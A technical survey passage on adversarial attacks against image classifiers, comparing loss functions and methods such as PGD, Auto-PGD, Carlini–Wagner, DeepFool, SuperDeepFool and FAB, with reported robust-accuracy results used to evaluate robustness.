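Cross-entropy also has a problem that exact arithmetic wouldn't fix. It depends only on the probability of the correct class, while the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. With ten classes, a loss below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ guarantees a correct label, because the correct class has more than half the probability. A loss above $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ guarantees a wrong label, and between these two values the label can be right or wrong.

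Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example of a correctly classified image with a higher cross-entropy loss than a misclassified version of the same image. The first version had a loss of 1.196, with 30% probability for the correct class and 20% for the runner-up. The misclassified version had a loss of 1.057, with 35% for the correct class and 57% for a single wrong class. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, PGD with cross-entropy failed on 190 CIFAR-10 images for which a Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded. PGD's versions of these images had a higher cross-entropy than the Carlini–Wagner versions, by 0.105 on average. Across their tests, such cases made up 1.5% to 3% of images.

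Spreading probability over many wrong classes should weaken an attack more when there are more classes. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) tested a gradient-free random search under an L∞ limit on a 1,000-class ImageNet network. The attack succeeded on 85.0% of images with cross-entropy and 98.7% with the margin loss. Keeping cross-entropy but fixing the leading wrong class as the target early in the run raised success to 98.0%. The choice of target mattered a great deal, since random targets cut success from 81% to 53% in a similar test with a smaller query budget. On two adversarially trained networks, fixing a target made no significant difference.

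### Climbing towards the wrong competitor

The margin loss always agrees with the label, but it follows one wrong class at a time and may follow one that it can't reach. The earlier linear example shows this. The logits are 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.5 for truck, the radius is 0.6, and truck rises three times as fast as dog. Starting from the original image, the three losses behave quite differently:

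- The margin loss has a gradient towards dog only, so the attack reaches the edge of the ball with the label still "cat".
- DLR also pushes down the third-ranked class, which here is truck, the only class within reach.
- Cross-entropy weights dog by 0.23 and truck by 0.14, but truck's faster rise makes its direction the stronger one. A single step of length 0.6 lifts truck to 2.08, and the attack succeeds.

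Random starting points help only partly. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) describes a classifier with one input and three classes. Moving right raises the score of one wrong class, but never above the correct class's score within the radius. Moving left raises the score of the other wrong class enough to change the prediction. An attack on the margin loss succeeds only if it starts on the left, so with two random starts it finds an adversarial example 75% of the time. Running one targeted attack per wrong class always finds one.

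They then drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes. On the inputs where an attack was possible, ordinary PGD with two starts succeeded 96.16% of the time. It never failed when both wrong classes were reachable, but its success rate fell to 92.39% when only one was. This is a problem for measuring robustness, because a more robust classifier leaves fewer wrong classes within reach, so the attack misses more of the adversarial examples that exist.

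Gowal and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, one targeted run per wrong class finds the best attack. Each run maximizes $z_t - z_y$, a linear function of the image, over an L2 ball cut off at the pixel range. That set is convex, so gradient ascent can't get stuck below the maximum. The margin loss, by contrast, is the largest of several linear functions and can have a separate local maximum for each. The proof does not cover deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues also construct examples in which ordinary PGD does better than targeted runs.

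### Targeted runs for an untargeted goal

Evaluators now commonly run a targeted attack toward each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, and count the image as a classifier failure if any run produces a wrong label. Carlini and colleagues give another reason to try this. Many untargeted attacks lower the correct class's score while targeted attacks raise another class's score, and these aims are not exact opposites.

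Croce and Hein's results on six networks trained for L2 robustness show the effect of the loss and of the targeting separately. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, so lower means a stronger attack. The radius is 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet:

| Network (accuracy without attack) | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | Targeted DLR, nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 (91.1) | 74.65 | 74.49 | 74.94 | 72.91 |
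| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 (90.8) | 69.60 | 70.06 | 70.20 | 69.24 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 (88.7) | 68.53 | 68.71 | 68.95 | 67.68 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (89.1) | 66.57 | 66.99 | 67.02 | 66.44 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 (88.0) | 66.19 | 66.54 | 66.53 | 66.09 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (55.3) | 31.5 | 30.7 | 30.9 | 28.3 |

Changing the loss in the untargeted attacks changed the result by less than one percentage point, and cross-entropy was the strongest loss on four of the six networks. Croce and Hein found much larger differences under L∞ limits, where the defences they tested included several with misleading gradients. The targeted attack beat the best untargeted attack on every network, by 0.1 to 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.4 on ImageNet. Part of that gain may come from extra computation, since the targeted attack used nine runs of 100 steps and the untargeted attacks used five.

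On ImageNet, nine targets cover fewer than 1% of the wrong classes and may leave out the nearest one. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rank the top 100 classes by the linear distance formula instead of by logit, and attack the nine with the smallest estimated distances. This method found adversarial examples in classes whose logits ranked 18th and 52nd, for ImageNet images on which AutoAttack, the standard test, had failed. In all their experiments, it succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and a few more, with about a fifth as many passes through the network.

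### Loss designs of 2025 and 2026

Yu and colleagues keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits before every step. They divide all the logits by the gap between the largest two, treating that gap as a constant, and multiply by a factor $t$ chosen to keep the gradient as far as possible from rounding error. An earlier version fixed $t$ at 1. Choosing $t$ this way changes little, as expected, since the best value with only two classes is about 1.28, which is close to 1.

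On five CIFAR-10 networks at an L2 radius of 0.5, a single 100-step run with the new loss gave a robust accuracy within 0.07 points of AutoAttack's, which took at least 4,900 steps. Robust accuracy was 0.12 to 1.18 points higher than AutoAttack's with plain cross-entropy, and 0.22 to 0.56 points higher with the margin loss. Fixing $t$ at 1 raised the measured robust accuracy by at most 0.01 points. Rescaling also changes how cross-entropy divides its weight among the wrong classes, so smaller rounding errors may not fully explain the gain.

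Other attacks use more than one loss. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found the margin loss the most reliable on average but weaker than cross-entropy on some networks. It got stronger attacks by switching losses partway through a run. *MOS-Attack* (2025) optimises either eight losses or a selected three together.

Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) lowers the probability of the correct class in its first stage. Later stages maximise a ratio that resembles DLR but uses probabilities. Each of these stages tries to lower the probability of a different high-ranking class so that the strongest wrong class gains. Liu and colleagues tested SDM on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34 at an L2 radius of 1.0. Against standard adversarial training, SDM made the network mislabel 72.6% of images, compared with 72.0% for Croce and Hein's version of PGD. Against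 three newer defences, its lead was 6 to 8 percentage points.

These L2 results need some caution because the networks were trained to resist L∞ changes and the comparison is between SDM and single attacks, without the nine targeted runs. Liu and colleagues describe SDM as the strongest attack at every radius, but in their CIFAR-10 figures Croce and Hein's PGD is slightly ahead at radii of 1.5 and above (93.1% against 92.6% at 1.5). The L2 update printed in the paper also takes the sign of each gradient entry, which would give a single step a length of about 11 when the radius is 1. If the other attacks used the same update, they were probably weaker than ordinary L2 attacks, and SDM's lead may be overstated.

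## Gradient attacks at a fixed radius

A fixed-radius attack searches the ball around the original image for an input with the highest possible surrogate loss. Most such attacks are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, follows the gradient in steps that increase the loss. Whenever a step leaves the ball, PGD projects the image back onto it.

### A single step

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the original image. A small change $v$ raises the loss by about $g^\top v$, so the best step of size $\alpha$ solves

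$$\max_{\|v\|_p \le \alpha} g^\top v.$$

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, define the steepest direction this way for any norm.

For L2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $g^\top v \le \|g\|_2\|v\|_2 \le \alpha\|g\|_2$. Only a full-length step along the gradient reaches that bound, so the steepest step is the gradient divided by its L2 norm, times the step size:

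$$v = \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

For L∞, each entry can move by up to $\alpha$ independently of the others. The loss therefore rises most when every entry moves the full $\alpha$ in the direction that raises it, so $v_i = \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$ and the loss rises by about $\alpha\|g\|_1$. For L1, the whole step goes into the entry with the largest gradient in absolute value, as *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) notes.

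With $\alpha = \varepsilon$, the sign step is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on handwritten 3s and 7s. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the sign step and the normalised L2 step are nearly optimal for their norms, each falling short of the highest loss in the ball by an amount of order $\varepsilon^2$. The shortfall can still be large at practical radii. Cinà and colleagues score attacks by how close they come, over a range of radii, to the best result any attack in their benchmark found for each image. On CIFAR-10 with the L2 norm, the one-step attack scored 37.9%, compared with 92.9% for a strong multi-step version of PGD.

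The normalised L2 step keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries and discards only its overall length. The sign step discards the relative sizes too, which can waste much of the perturbation budget in an L2 attack. For the gradient (3, 4), a sign step scaled to the same L2 length raises the loss 99% as much as the normalised step, to first order. But if 100 of the 3,072 entries in a CIFAR-10 image carry nearly all of the gradient, in equal shares, the sign step puts most of its length into entries that hardly affect the loss, and raises it only about 18% as much. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) examines whether discarding magnitudes also hurts L∞ attacks.

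Discarding the gradient's length helps because, as Maini and colleagues note, gradients at the original image are typically too small for efficient progress. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a network that resisted the PGD attack it was trained against but was less robust to sign-based attacks. The paper attributes the success of those attacks to ignoring the gradient's magnitude. Nearly all the top attacks in Cinà and colleagues' benchmark also set the step length independently of the gradient's length.

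Code usually adds a small constant to the gradient norm to avoid dividing by zero, as *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) does for its L2 attack. When the gradient is very small, this can make the step too short, which is the problem that normalising solves. For example, adding $10^{-10}$ to a gradient norm of $10^{-12}$ shrinks the step to about 1% of its intended length.

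### Projected gradient descent, step by step

PGD repeats the single step and recomputes the gradient each time. In an L2 ball it works as follows:

1. Start at $\delta = 0$ or at a random point in the ball, clipped to the pixel range.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at $x + \delta$.
3. Take a normalised step to $z = \delta + \alpha g/\|g\|_2$.
4. If $z$ is longer than ε, multiply it by $\varepsilon/\|z\|_2$. This is the projection onto the ball, the nearest point inside it.
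5. Clip every entry of $x + z$ to between 0 and 1, and take the result as the new image.
6. Stop if the label is wrong or the steps have run out. Otherwise return to stage 2.

In 3,072 dimensions, half the volume of a ball lies within 0.03% of the radius from its surface, so a uniformly random starting perturbation already has almost the full allowed length. The later steps have to turn it towards a useful direction.

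The attack stops after a set number of steps, even if the loss could still rise. Stopping at the first wrong label is fine for measuring robust accuracy, because one adversarial example is enough to show that the classifier isn't robust on that input. Code that runs to the end and returns only the last image can miss an adversarial example found at an earlier step. Cinà and colleagues found this flaw in many implementations, so their benchmark records the best image from the whole run.

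Here is an example with two pixels, a radius of 0.5 and a step of 0.4, starting from zero:

| Stage | δ | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Step along gradient (3, 4) | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.40 |
| Step along gradient (1, 0) | (0.64, 0.32) | 0.72 |
| Projection onto the ball | (0.447, 0.224) | 0.50 |

The first gradient has norm 5, so the first step is 0.4 times the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). The second step changes only the first pixel, but the projection then shrinks both entries of the perturbation by the same factor, so the second pixel loses some of its earlier change.

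### The ball and the pixel range together

Suppose the first pixel can rise by only 0.3 before it reaches full brightness. Clipping (0.447, 0.224) gives (0.3, 0.224), which has a length of 0.37. The projection shrank the second entry unnecessarily, because it used a first entry larger than the pixel range allows. The nearest point to (0.64, 0.32) that satisfies both limits is (0.3, 0.32), which has a length of 0.44.

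L∞ attacks avoid this problem because both limits apply to each entry separately. Their projection clips each entry of the change to between −ε and ε (*Multiple Perturbation Attack*, 2022). In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) show that for L2, clipping and scaling in either order always produces an allowed image, but neither order is guaranteed to find the nearest one. They report that clipping first comes much closer in practice than scaling first.

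The exact L2 projection isn't hard to compute. Each entry of the result is

$$\delta_i = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{z_i}{1+\lambda},\ -x_i,\ 1-x_i\right),$$

where $\lambda = 0$ if clipping alone brings the change inside the ball. Otherwise $\lambda$ is the positive number that makes its length exactly ε, which binary search can find. *Mind the box* (2021) works out the corresponding projection for L1, where the shortcut does more damage.

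More steps don't fully repair the error if the step size stays fixed. Let the loss be the sum of the two changes, so that the gradient always points along (1, 1), and keep the radius of 0.5, the step of 0.4 and the limit of 0.3 on the first pixel. After many steps, the methods settle here:

| Projection | Final δ | Length | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale, then clip | (0.30, 0.37) | 0.48 | 0.67 |
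| Clip, then scale | (0.19, 0.46) | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Exact | (0.30, 0.40) | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Clipping first uses the full length but distributes it poorly among the coordinates, so it isn't always the better shortcut. With steps of 0.04, both shortcuts come within 1% of the best possible rise. An inexact projection therefore matters less for an attack that shrinks its steps as it runs.

### Auto-PGD

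In PGD, the evaluator must choose the step size, and a poor choice makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to choose the step size automatically, so the evaluator sets only the number of steps.

Each APGD step first finds the point $z$ that ordinary PGD would move to from the current image $x^{(k)}$. It then combines this move with the previous one:

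$$x^{(k+1)} = P\left(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\right),$$

where $P$ is the projection onto the allowed images. The last term is momentum, which carries over a quarter of the previous move. It needs no extra gradient, so a step still costs one forward and one backward pass.

The step size starts at 2ε, the diameter of the ball. APGD reconsiders it at checkpoints, which in a 100-step run fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these holds:

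- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since.

Between steps 22 and 41, for example, at least 15 of the 19 steps must raise the loss, or the attack halves the step size. After each halving, the search resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. At a radius of 0.5, the step size can fall from 1.0 to about 0.008 by step 93.

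Long steps let the attack explore the ball, and short steps let it raise the loss further near the best point it has found. The checkpoints scale with the number of iterations, so a longer run explores for longer. In Croce and Hein's L∞ tests, runs with more iterations raised the loss more slowly at first but eventually reached higher values, while PGD with a fixed step size levelled off early.

### What each part adds

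On networks trained for L2 robustness, these refinements make almost no difference. Croce and Hein ran every version below with cross-entropy, 100 steps and five random starts. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent, at a radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet:

| Network | PGD, step ε/10 | PGD, step ε/4 | PGD, step 2ε | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | PGD with momentum, step 2ε | APGD |
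|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 (91.1 without attack) | 74.81 | 74.74 | 74.60 | 74.75 | 74.63 | 74.65 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 (90.8) | 69.68 | 69.65 | 69.58 | 69.63 | 69.62 | 69.60 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 68.64 | 68.60 | 68.55 | 68.58 | 68.56 | 68.53 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 66.60 | 66.58 | 66.63 | 66.58 | 66.58 | 66.57 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 66.22 | 66.21 | 66.29 | 66.21 | 66.21 | 66.19 |
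| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 31.9 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 31.5 | 31.6 | 31.5 |

The step size varies by a factor of 20, yet robust accuracy on any CIFAR-10 network varies by at most 0.21 percentage points. Adding momentum at a given step size changes accuracy by at most 0.08 points. On the first two networks, plain PGD with the longest step is slightly stronger than APGD. On ImageNet, the results differ by at most four of 1,000 images.

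The evidence for APGD comes mainly from L∞ tests, which covered many more defences. On one CIFAR-10 network, plain PGD with the DLR loss gave a robust accuracy of 61.4% with a step of ε/10, 53.8% with ε/4 and 38.2% with 2ε. An evaluator who picked the shortest step would have overstated robustness by at least 23 points. APGD gave a little over 40% without tuning. Croce and Hein suspect that 2ε works best in such cases because steps that long amount to a random search partly guided by the gradient.

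In those L∞ tests, the best plain PGD left 87.2% robust accuracy on one MNIST network, the best PGD with momentum left 86.3%, and APGD left 84.7%. So momentum accounted for 0.9 points of the gain, and step halving together with the return to the best image accounted for 1.6. Croce and Hein didn't test those last two separately, so it's unclear which matters more.

Cinà and colleagues' benchmark supports adaptive steps more than momentum. None of the attacks that ranked first for any norm used a fixed step size, while only some of the best attacks used momentum.

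### More steps and more restarts

A restart runs the attack again from a new random point, and the evaluator counts the attack as successful if any run succeeds. If each run has an independent 10% chance of finding an adversarial example, 20 runs find at least one 88% of the time. Restarts don't help when the attack fails from every starting point.

Restarts barely lower the measured robust accuracy of L2-trained networks. Croce and Hein's single-run and five-run results for APGD with cross-entropy differ by 0.02 to 0.05 points on the five CIFAR-10 networks, and both are 31.5% on the ImageNet network. The extra runs are more useful when they target different classes, which lowered robust accuracy more on all six networks.

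Restarts mattered more in the experiments that made PGD the standard attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained an MNIST network against PGD with sign steps and an L∞ radius of 0.3. They then attacked it with different budgets:

| Steps per run | Robust accuracy, one run | Robust accuracy, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
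| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that its MNIST network kept 95.6% accuracy against a single full-size sign step. On its CIFAR-10 network, at an L∞ radius of 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 56.1% with one step to 50.0% with seven and 45.8% with 20.

Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated local maxima with similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much better maxima. One run may still be too few, because two maxima with similar losses can fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary, and the 20 runs in the table cut robust accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points. The experiment also used cross-entropy in L∞ balls, so it gives only indirect evidence about L2 attacks.

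Liang and colleagues argue that 100 steps are too few for APGD. They ran it for 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 steps on 85 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and found that the highest loss often came after step 100. But in a 500-step run, APGD keeps its step size at the maximum until its first checkpoint at step 110, so the highest loss would probably come after step 100 even if a 100-step run worked just as well.

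A better test is whether a more careful search finds more adversarial examples. Liang and colleagues built one from a general-purpose solver that handles the ball and the pixel range as explicit constraints. It stops when both limits hold to within a set tolerance and the solution is close to a stationary point, where no small allowed change would improve the loss to first order. The table combines the results of cross-entropy and the margin loss for each method, and gives robust accuracy in per cent:

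| Dataset and L2 radius | APGD | Solver | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 80.92 | 80.87 | 80.77 |
| ImageNet subset, 4.7 | 40.86 | 40.60 | 40.46 |

The solver took roughly ten times as long as APGD and lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.3 points. On these two networks, neither APGD's step limit nor its inexact projection seems to have made it miss many adversarial examples.

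When queries are limited, restarts can make an attack weaker. Cinà and colleagues allowed 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and one software library's version of APGD divided them among five random starts instead of using one. In the L1 tests on CIFAR-10, that version scored about 26%, compared with 91% for the original code.

Two versions of APGD also scored 95.9% and 36.2% on ImageNet with the L2 norm. Cinà and colleagues observe that the weaker one used cross-entropy and the stronger one DLR. The loss alone seems unlikely to explain the 60-point gap, since changing the loss moved Croce and Hein's L2 result on ImageNet by less than one point. The choice of code mattered far more in this comparison than momentum or the step size did in Croce and Hein's L2 tests.

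### An early L2 result that was too good

Mądry and colleagues also tested their L∞-trained networks against L2-bounded PGD. The MNIST network kept fairly good accuracy even at a radius of 4.5, large enough that they thought the altered digits could confuse a person.

Later work showed that the attack had missed many adversarial examples. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) reports that attacks using second derivatives or only the predicted labels did far better than gradient descent at finding L2 adversarial examples for this network. In the paper's own experiments, an MNIST network trained against L∞ attacks appeared more robust to L2 PGD than one trained against L2 attacks.

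One explanation in the literature is that the network's gradients are unusually small. Normalising the steps would correct for that, unless the gradients are exactly zero. They may well be, since the 2019 paper found that such networks learn to apply a threshold to pixel values, and a filter that outputs zero below its threshold has no gradient there. An L2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but can't use the gradient to choose them. Random restarts probably wouldn't help much, because a random change of length 4.5 moves a typical MNIST pixel by only about 0.16, well within the 0.3 that the network had learned to withstand.

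## Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation

PGD's loss does not depend on the length of the perturbation, so it does not favour perturbations shorter than the full radius. A minimum-norm attack must cause a misclassification while keeping the perturbation short, and these aims conflict. Penalty methods add the length to the loss. Boundary methods step to the decision boundary and then search along it for a point closer to the original input. Other attacks adjust the radius as they run, or treat misclassification as a constraint in an optimisation problem.

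### Penalty methods: L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner

Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of squared length and loss. In Carlini and Wagner's notation it is

$$c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + \mathrm{loss}(x+\delta), \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n,$$

where the loss is typically the cross-entropy of a chosen wrong label. If $c$ is too large, the change is short but the label stays right. If $c$ is too small, the attack succeeds with a needlessly long change. A line search therefore solves the whole problem again for several values of $c$. The solver, L-BFGS, estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients, and the version used here handles the pixel limits directly.

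The attack is slow because it solves an optimization problem repeatedly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed it on a laptop at over 4 seconds for an MNIST digit and over 50 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, depending on the network.

L-BFGS fails when the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Carlini and Wagner showed this on networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that increased the average sum of the logits' absolute values from 5.8 to 482. L-BFGS worked on these networks once Carlini and Wagner replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on the logits.

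Their own L2 attack puts the constant on the loss instead:

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $t$ is the target class. With $\kappa = 0$, the second term reaches zero once the target's logit equals the largest of the others, and the attack then minimizes only the length of the perturbation. With a larger $\kappa$, the attack continues until the target's logit exceeds the others by at least $\kappa$. The resulting perturbation is longer, but the network makes the error with more confidence, which is useful for fooling a second network with the same image. An evaluator who wants the shortest perturbation sets $\kappa$ to zero.

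The untargeted form replaces the difference of logits with the margin, $Z_y - \max_{k\ne y} Z_k$, so that any wrong class will do.

To keep the pixels in range, the attack optimises a new variable $w$ for each entry and computes the pixel value as

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac12(\tanh w_i + 1),$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. The optimiser can then move $w$ freely. The drawback is that a pixel with value $v$ changes by only $2v(1-v)$ per unit of $w$, so nearly black or nearly white pixels respond slowly. A pixel at 0.01 moves about 25 times more slowly than one at 0.5.

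The change of variables also made little difference. When the attack used the logit margin on MNIST, the mean perturbation length for the easiest target was 1.94 with the change of variables and 1.95 with clipping after each step. For the hardest target, clipping found slightly shorter perturbations, with a mean of 5.89 against 6.03.

### Choosing the constant

A linear classifier shows why every image needs its own $c$. Let the margin be $m$, and let it fall at a rate $g$ per unit of length in the best direction. After a change of length $s$ in that direction, the objective is $s^2 + c(m - gs)$ as long as the label is right. Setting the derivative to zero gives $s = cg/2$. The attack reaches the boundary, at $s = m/g$, only if

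$$c \ge \frac{2m}{g^2}.$$

With $m = 1$ and $g = 1$, the threshold is 2. If the margin falls ten times as fast, the threshold is 0.02.

In the linear case, any larger $c$ gives the same answer. In a deep network, a large $c$ makes the first steps follow whatever direction lowers the loss fastest, and the search may never find a shorter perturbation. In a test of one loss on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and that with $c$ above 1 it always succeeded but produced longer perturbations. The smallest $c$ that worked gave a perturbation within 5% of the shortest length over all values of $c$ in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases. Their attack finds this $c$ by a modified binary search.

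This search takes a lot of computation. Their comparison of loss functions took 400,000 queries for one image and one target. Most of those queries were probably unnecessary, since in 92% of cases the optimiser came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 of 10,000 steps. The attack was still typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks.

The extra computation did find much shorter changes than DeepFool, the fastest rival at the time:

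| Network | Mean L2 length, Carlini–Wagner (closest target) | Mean L2 length, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 0.32 | 0.91 |

The CIFAR-10 figure of 0.17 probably understates how far correctly labelled images are from an error. The network was 80% accurate, and if the images it already mislabelled were counted as zeros, the mean for the rest was about 0.21.

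Perturbations this small are also sensitive to rounding. Rounding every entry to a whole grey level typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of about 0.06, a third of the mean perturbation length in the table. Carlini and Wagner rounded every result and, where that undid the attack, changed one pixel value at a time until the classifier mislabelled the image again.

The Carlini–Wagner attack can fail badly with fixed settings. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) ran it on an MNIST network trained for robustness. It succeeded on fewer than 5% of the images after 90,000 gradient computations per image, while three other attacks each succeeded on more than 99% with at most 1,000. An evaluator who used only the Carlini–Wagner attack would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

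### DeepFool and its overshoot

DeepFool avoids the constant altogether. It treats the network as a linear classifier, moves to the nearest boundary of that classifier, and repeats:

1. Estimate the distance to each wrong class $k$ with the linear formula, using the gradient $w_k$ of the difference between its logit and the original label's.
2. Pick the class with the smallest estimate and move by exactly that distance along $w_k$.
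3. If the label hasn't changed, return to stage 1 from the new image.

The steps often converge to a point exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1.02 to push the image across it. They found that fewer than three rounds were usually enough. Each round needs a gradient for every class considered, which takes little computation with ten classes but a lot with 1,000.

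The DeepFool paper reports the L2 length of the perturbation as a percentage of the image's own L2 length. On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3%, compared with 2.4% for L-BFGS and 12% for a single gradient-sign step. On GoogLeNet with ImageNet images, DeepFool's average was 0.19%. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image on the CIFAR-10 network, while L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds.

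DeepFool is fast, but it can return a larger perturbation than necessary because it has no step that moves the image back towards its starting point. Suppose the margin at a distance $s$ along some line is $1 - s - s^2$. The margin initially falls at a rate of 1, so DeepFool moves to $s = 1$, where the margin is −1. The label is now wrong, so the attack stops. The boundary is at $s = 0.62$, so after the extra 2% the reported perturbation is 65% longer than necessary.

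Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues looked for this overshoot by shrinking DeepFool's perturbations on a CIFAR-10 network. Shrinking a minimal perturbation by any amount should restore the original label, but most of DeepFool's still caused misclassification until they were about 10% shorter.

Their second test checked the direction of the change. The shortest change must meet the boundary at a right angle, since otherwise moving along the boundary would lead to a closer point. The cosine of the angle between the change and the perpendicular to the boundary should therefore be 1. For DeepFool it averaged 0.89 on LeNet, a small network, but 0.14 on a ResNet-18 and 0.21 on a larger residual network, so on modern networks DeepFool usually reaches the boundary well away from the nearest point.

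SuperDeepFool corrects the direction. It runs DeepFool to a misclassified image $\tilde{x}$, computes the boundary's perpendicular $w$ there, and keeps only the part of the change that lies along $w$:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \frac{(\tilde{x}-x)^\top w}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

Suppose an image is at the origin and DeepFool moves it to (0.6, 0.8), a change of length 1.0. If the perpendicular to the boundary there points along (1, 0), the correction moves the image to (0.6, 0), reducing the length to 0.6. This is the nearest point on the boundary if the boundary is flat. If it curves away, the new image may get its original label back, in which case the attack runs DeepFool again from there.

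On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, SuperDeepFool reduced the median perturbation length from 0.26 to 0.09 but raised the average number of gradient computations from 14 to 25. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, the median fell from 1.36 to 0.80, and gradient computations rose from 34 to 49.

Searching along the line back to the original image can remove DeepFool's overshoot but not its error in direction, so the search helps separate the effects of the two. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it cut DeepFool's median perturbation from 1.36 to 1.13, most of the way to SuperDeepFool's 1.04. On a normally trained network, it cut the median only from 0.19 to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool reached 0.09, so the error in direction was evidently the larger problem there.

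These results also cast doubt on the mean of 0.85 that Carlini and Wagner reported for DeepFool. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with the same architecture and got a median of 0.15 from DeepFool. The gap could come from comparing a mean with a median and from the networks' different weights, but Carlini and Wagner's reimplementation may also have been weaker than the original.

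SuperDeepFool stops when it finds an adversarial perturbation, so an evaluator can't use more queries to find a smaller one. A targeted version also failed on 1.8% of images, and its developers leave the explanation to future work.

### Staying close to the boundary: FAB and the Brendel attack

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) also starts from DeepFool's linear approximation, but every step includes a pull towards the original image. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, project two points onto the approximate boundary: the current image $x^{(i)}$ and the original $x$. The next image is a weighted average,

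$$x^{(i+1)} = (1-\alpha)\,P(x^{(i)}) + \alpha\,P(x), \qquad \alpha = \min\left(\frac{a}{a+b},\ \alpha_{\max}\right),$$

where $P$ is the projection and $a$ and $b$ are the distances of the current and the original image from the approximate boundary. The projection takes account of the pixel range exactly, whereas DeepFool ignores it. The full attack also steps slightly past the boundary, by 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

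The weight $\alpha$ is small when the current image is near the boundary, because the linear approximation is reliable only near the current image. Suppose the original image is at the origin, the current one is at (0.5, 0.8), and the approximate boundary is the line where the first entry equals 0.6. The current image is 0.1 from this line and the original is 0.6 from it, so the ratio is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6) ≈ 0.14, and the usual cap of 0.1 applies. The two images project to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0), and the average with weight 0.1 on the second is (0.6, 0.72). The perturbation's length is 0.94, compared with 1.0 for the plain projection of the current image. SuperDeepFool would go straight to (0.6, 0), which is better if the boundary is flat but riskier if it curves.

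Whenever the classifier mislabels the image, FAB moves the image 10% of the way back to the original and continues from there, so the search crosses the boundary closer and closer to the original. At the end, FAB uses a few forward passes to locate the boundary more precisely on the line between the best adversarial example and the original. Each restart begins at a random point half as far from the original as the best adversarial example so far.

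Each step takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass computes a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of time and memory with 1,000 classes, so a targeted version computes the gradient for one class at a time and counts any wrong label as a success.

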